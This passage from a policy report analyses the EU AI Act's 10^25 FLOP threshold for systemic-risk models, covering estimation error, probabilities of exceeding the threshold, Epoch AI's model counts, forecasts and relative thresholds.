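The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 but did not change this threshold, which is still 10²⁵ FLOP in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* (text as of 27 July 2026). The Commission can change it without a new law. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted it raised. Erben and colleagues recommended 10²⁶ FLOP, which only two of the 25 figures in Epoch AI's list exceed. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the threshold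 among the Commission's priorities for the year. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to a change.

The US government's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. In May 2025, the government said it would rescind the framework. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same threshold.

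### What a 30% margin allows

Under the Commission's 30% margin, a provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. If the reported figure is between 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵, the true value could be on either side of the threshold. The Commission bases the duty to notify on the estimate itself, so a provider in that range whose estimate is below the threshold doesn't have to notify, but it must keep monitoring its compute.

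Outsiders can sometimes match this accuracy. If they know the chip-hours and assume 40% utilization when the true figure is between 30% and 50%, the true compute is within 25% of their estimate. That leaves little room for other errors. If the true chip-hours were also 10% higher than the published number, the compute could be 37.5% above the estimate.

If an estimate assumes 40% utilization but the real figure could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, the true compute could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 times the estimate, which exceeds a margin of 30% either way. No other assumed value would bring the whole range within the margin, because the top of the range is three times the bottom and the margin allows a ratio of only 1.3 ÷ 0.7, or 1.86.

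The Commission's estimate for an image generator, 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP at an assumed 50% utilization, is just above the threshold for general-purpose models. If utilization were below 46%, the estimate would fall under the threshold.

Counting operations is more accurate when the developer has published the parameter and token counts. The estimate is the product of these two numbers and a constant. For a large dense model trained mostly on short texts, the right constant is usually between 6 and 7, so the true compute is usually no more than 17% above an estimate made with 6, which is well within the margin. An outsider may still miss work that the Commission counts toward the 10²⁵ threshold, such as generating private synthetic data.

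### From an estimate to a probability

An estimator who can't meet the margin can still say how likely a model is to exceed the threshold. If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and the 90% range is a factor of F in either direction, the distance from the estimate to the threshold in standard deviations is

**z = 1.645 × log(threshold ÷ estimate) ÷ log(F)**

The probability that a model is above the threshold is the share of the bell curve above z. For a model estimated at 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP with a 90% range of a factor of 3, z is 1.645 × 0.155 ÷ 0.477, or 0.53, and the probability is about 30%. If the range is a factor of 10, z is 0.25 and the probability is about 40%.

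| Estimate (FLOP) | Factor of 1.3 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁴ | Under 1% | 4% | 19% | 28% |
| 7 × 10²⁴ | 1% | 30% | 40% | 43% |
| 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 99% | 73% | 61% | 58% |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | Over 99% | 95% | 78% | 70% |

The last three columns match Epoch AI's confidence labels. The less certain the estimate, the closer the probability is to 50%.

The expected number of models above the threshold is the sum of each model's probability of being above it. If each of the 25 compute estimates in Epoch AI's list is accurate to within a factor of 3, the expected number is about 21. Epoch AI also names 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but can't rule out. If those have an average chance of just under 20% of being above it, they add about four to the expected number, bringing it back to about 25.

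### How Epoch AI searched

Epoch AI's staff reviewed all recent releases from seven companies known to have enough chips: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. To find large models from other developers, they searched benchmark results and leaderboards for any model that scored at least as well as the weakest one known to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. For Chinese leaderboards, they set a lower bar, using models known to be just under the threshold, such as Llama 3 70B. They also checked the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, and then estimated each candidate's training compute.

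Video generators have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI's staff compared the quality of their output. Meta's Movie Gen had used slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Users preferred OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 to Movie Gen, and both companies had more than enough computing power for a run of that size, so Epoch AI put both models above the threshold. It found no models that large for images, audio, biology or games.

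A search based on performance can miss a model that used a lot of compute but performed badly. It can also include efficient models that used less than 10²⁵ FLOP, and estimating compute from benchmark scores doesn't reliably exclude them. When Epoch AI tested this kind of estimate on seven models with known compute, two of the estimates were on the wrong side of the threshold. The estimate for Qwen-2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 7.9 × 10²⁴, and the estimate for Llama 3 70B was 2.0 × 10²⁵ instead of 6.3 × 10²⁴. Of the tested models below the threshold, these two were the closest to it.

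Counting entries may overstate the number of models in the legal sense. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model. Epoch AI lists GPT-4o, o1 and o3 separately, but the Commission would probably count them as one model if OpenAI built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o, as Kourabi and Patel report. The Act also applies only to models offered in the EU.

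### Why noisy estimates inflate a count

Smaller models outnumber larger ones, so random errors in compute estimates move more models above a threshold than below it. Suppose 100 models used slightly less than the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and 50 used slightly more. If errors put a fifth of each group on the wrong side, 20 models move up and 10 move down, and the estimated count above the threshold is 60 instead of 50.

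The size of the effect depends on how quickly the number of models falls as compute rises. When the Commission published its guidelines, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* gave Epoch AI's count above 10²³ FLOP as at least 201, with another 126 possible. That is about six times the count above 10²⁵, with or without the doubtful models, so the number falls by a factor of about 2.5 for each tenfold increase in compute. If the number above a threshold is proportional to compute to the power of −a, independent errors multiply the count by

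**e^(a²σ² ÷ 2)**

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors in natural logarithms. Here a is about 0.4. The count is then 4% too high if every estimate has a 90% range of a factor of 3, and 17% too high if the range is a factor of 10. The true effect may be larger, because the number of models falls faster near the top. Epoch AI's list has 25 figures at or above 10²⁵ and only two above 10²⁶.

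The same imbalance affects the probability for a single model. An estimate of 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP is more likely to overstate a smaller model's compute than to understate a larger one's. If the estimator hasn't already allowed for this, the probabilities of 30% and 40% both fall to about 21%.

Missing models make a count too low. For 2023, Epoch AI had compute figures for only 44 of 70 notable base models. The gap is wider at lower thresholds, where fewer models are notable enough for detailed study. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models likely to be above 10²³ FLOP, but only 84 of them were notable and had a specific estimate. A count based on those 84 would be too low by a factor of almost four, a much larger error than noise causes. Models that a developer keeps for internal research are also missing, but the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes them until they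 reach the market.

### Forecasts of the number of models

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (April 2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. They expected the world's total compute for AI to grow about 4.1× a year and assigned 30–40% of it to training released models. They then divided that share among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

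| Forecast | Threshold (FLOP) | Date | Number of models | Includes errors in individual estimates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁵ | End of 2028 | 103–306 | No |
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁶ | End of 2028 | 45–148 | No |
| Erben and colleagues | 10²⁵ | August 2025 to August 2026 | 25–2,007 | Not stated |
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ | 2030 | 61–528 | No |

Kumar and Manning's 90% range comes from varying the growth in total compute, its division among models and the share used by the largest one. They take the compute figure for each past model as given. Epoch AI's range runs from a cautious to an aggressive scenario for investment and the number of models. Its forecast lets utilization in future runs vary from 20% to 60%, but this hardly affects the result because investment is far more uncertain.

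Leaving out errors in individual estimates has little effect on these forecasts. If every past figure were 20% too low, the projection would shift by about two months, the time compute takes to grow by 25% at 4.1× a year. Even a threefold error would shift it by only nine months.

The latest detailed count is still Epoch AI's list of 33 models, whose newest entries date from about mid-2025. The total would have to grow from there by a factor of 1.4 to 1.9 a year to reach Kumar and Manning's range. In April 2026 Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months, which would put the total on course to reach the low end of the range well before 2028.

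The range from Erben and colleagues is far wider, even though it covers much nearer dates. The count of 33 is near the bottom of that range, and reaching 2,007 by August 2026 would have required a 60-fold increase in about a year. They seem to have extended two curves fitted to past counts, without limiting total compute as Kumar and Manning do. A range this wide does little to help a regulator decide how many staff to hire.

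### Thresholds relative to the largest model

A regulator could instead set the threshold at a fraction of the largest training run so far, such as a tenth. Kumar and Manning expect such a rule to cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, while the number of new models above a fixed threshold rises each year.

If the constant c is wrong by the same proportion for every model, the error doesn't affect a threshold set as a share of the largest model's compute. Suppose the largest model used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and another used 4 × 10²⁵, or 13% as much. If both estimates are 20% too low, they become 2.4 × 10²⁶ and 3.2 × 10²⁵, and the second is still 13% of the first. But if the estimator used c only for the smaller model and worked out the largest model's compute from chip-hours, the error won't cancel and the ratio will be wrong.

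A relative threshold also depends heavily on one estimate. The largest figure in Epoch AI's 2025 list is 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok 3. Six of the 25 models with figures are above a threshold set at a tenth of that. If the Grok 3 figure were three times too high, correcting it would lower the threshold to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 19 models would be above it. For this reason, Erben and colleagues suggest using the trend across several frontier models. If the threshold were tied to the geometric mean of the ten largest models, a threefold error in one figure would move it by only 12%.
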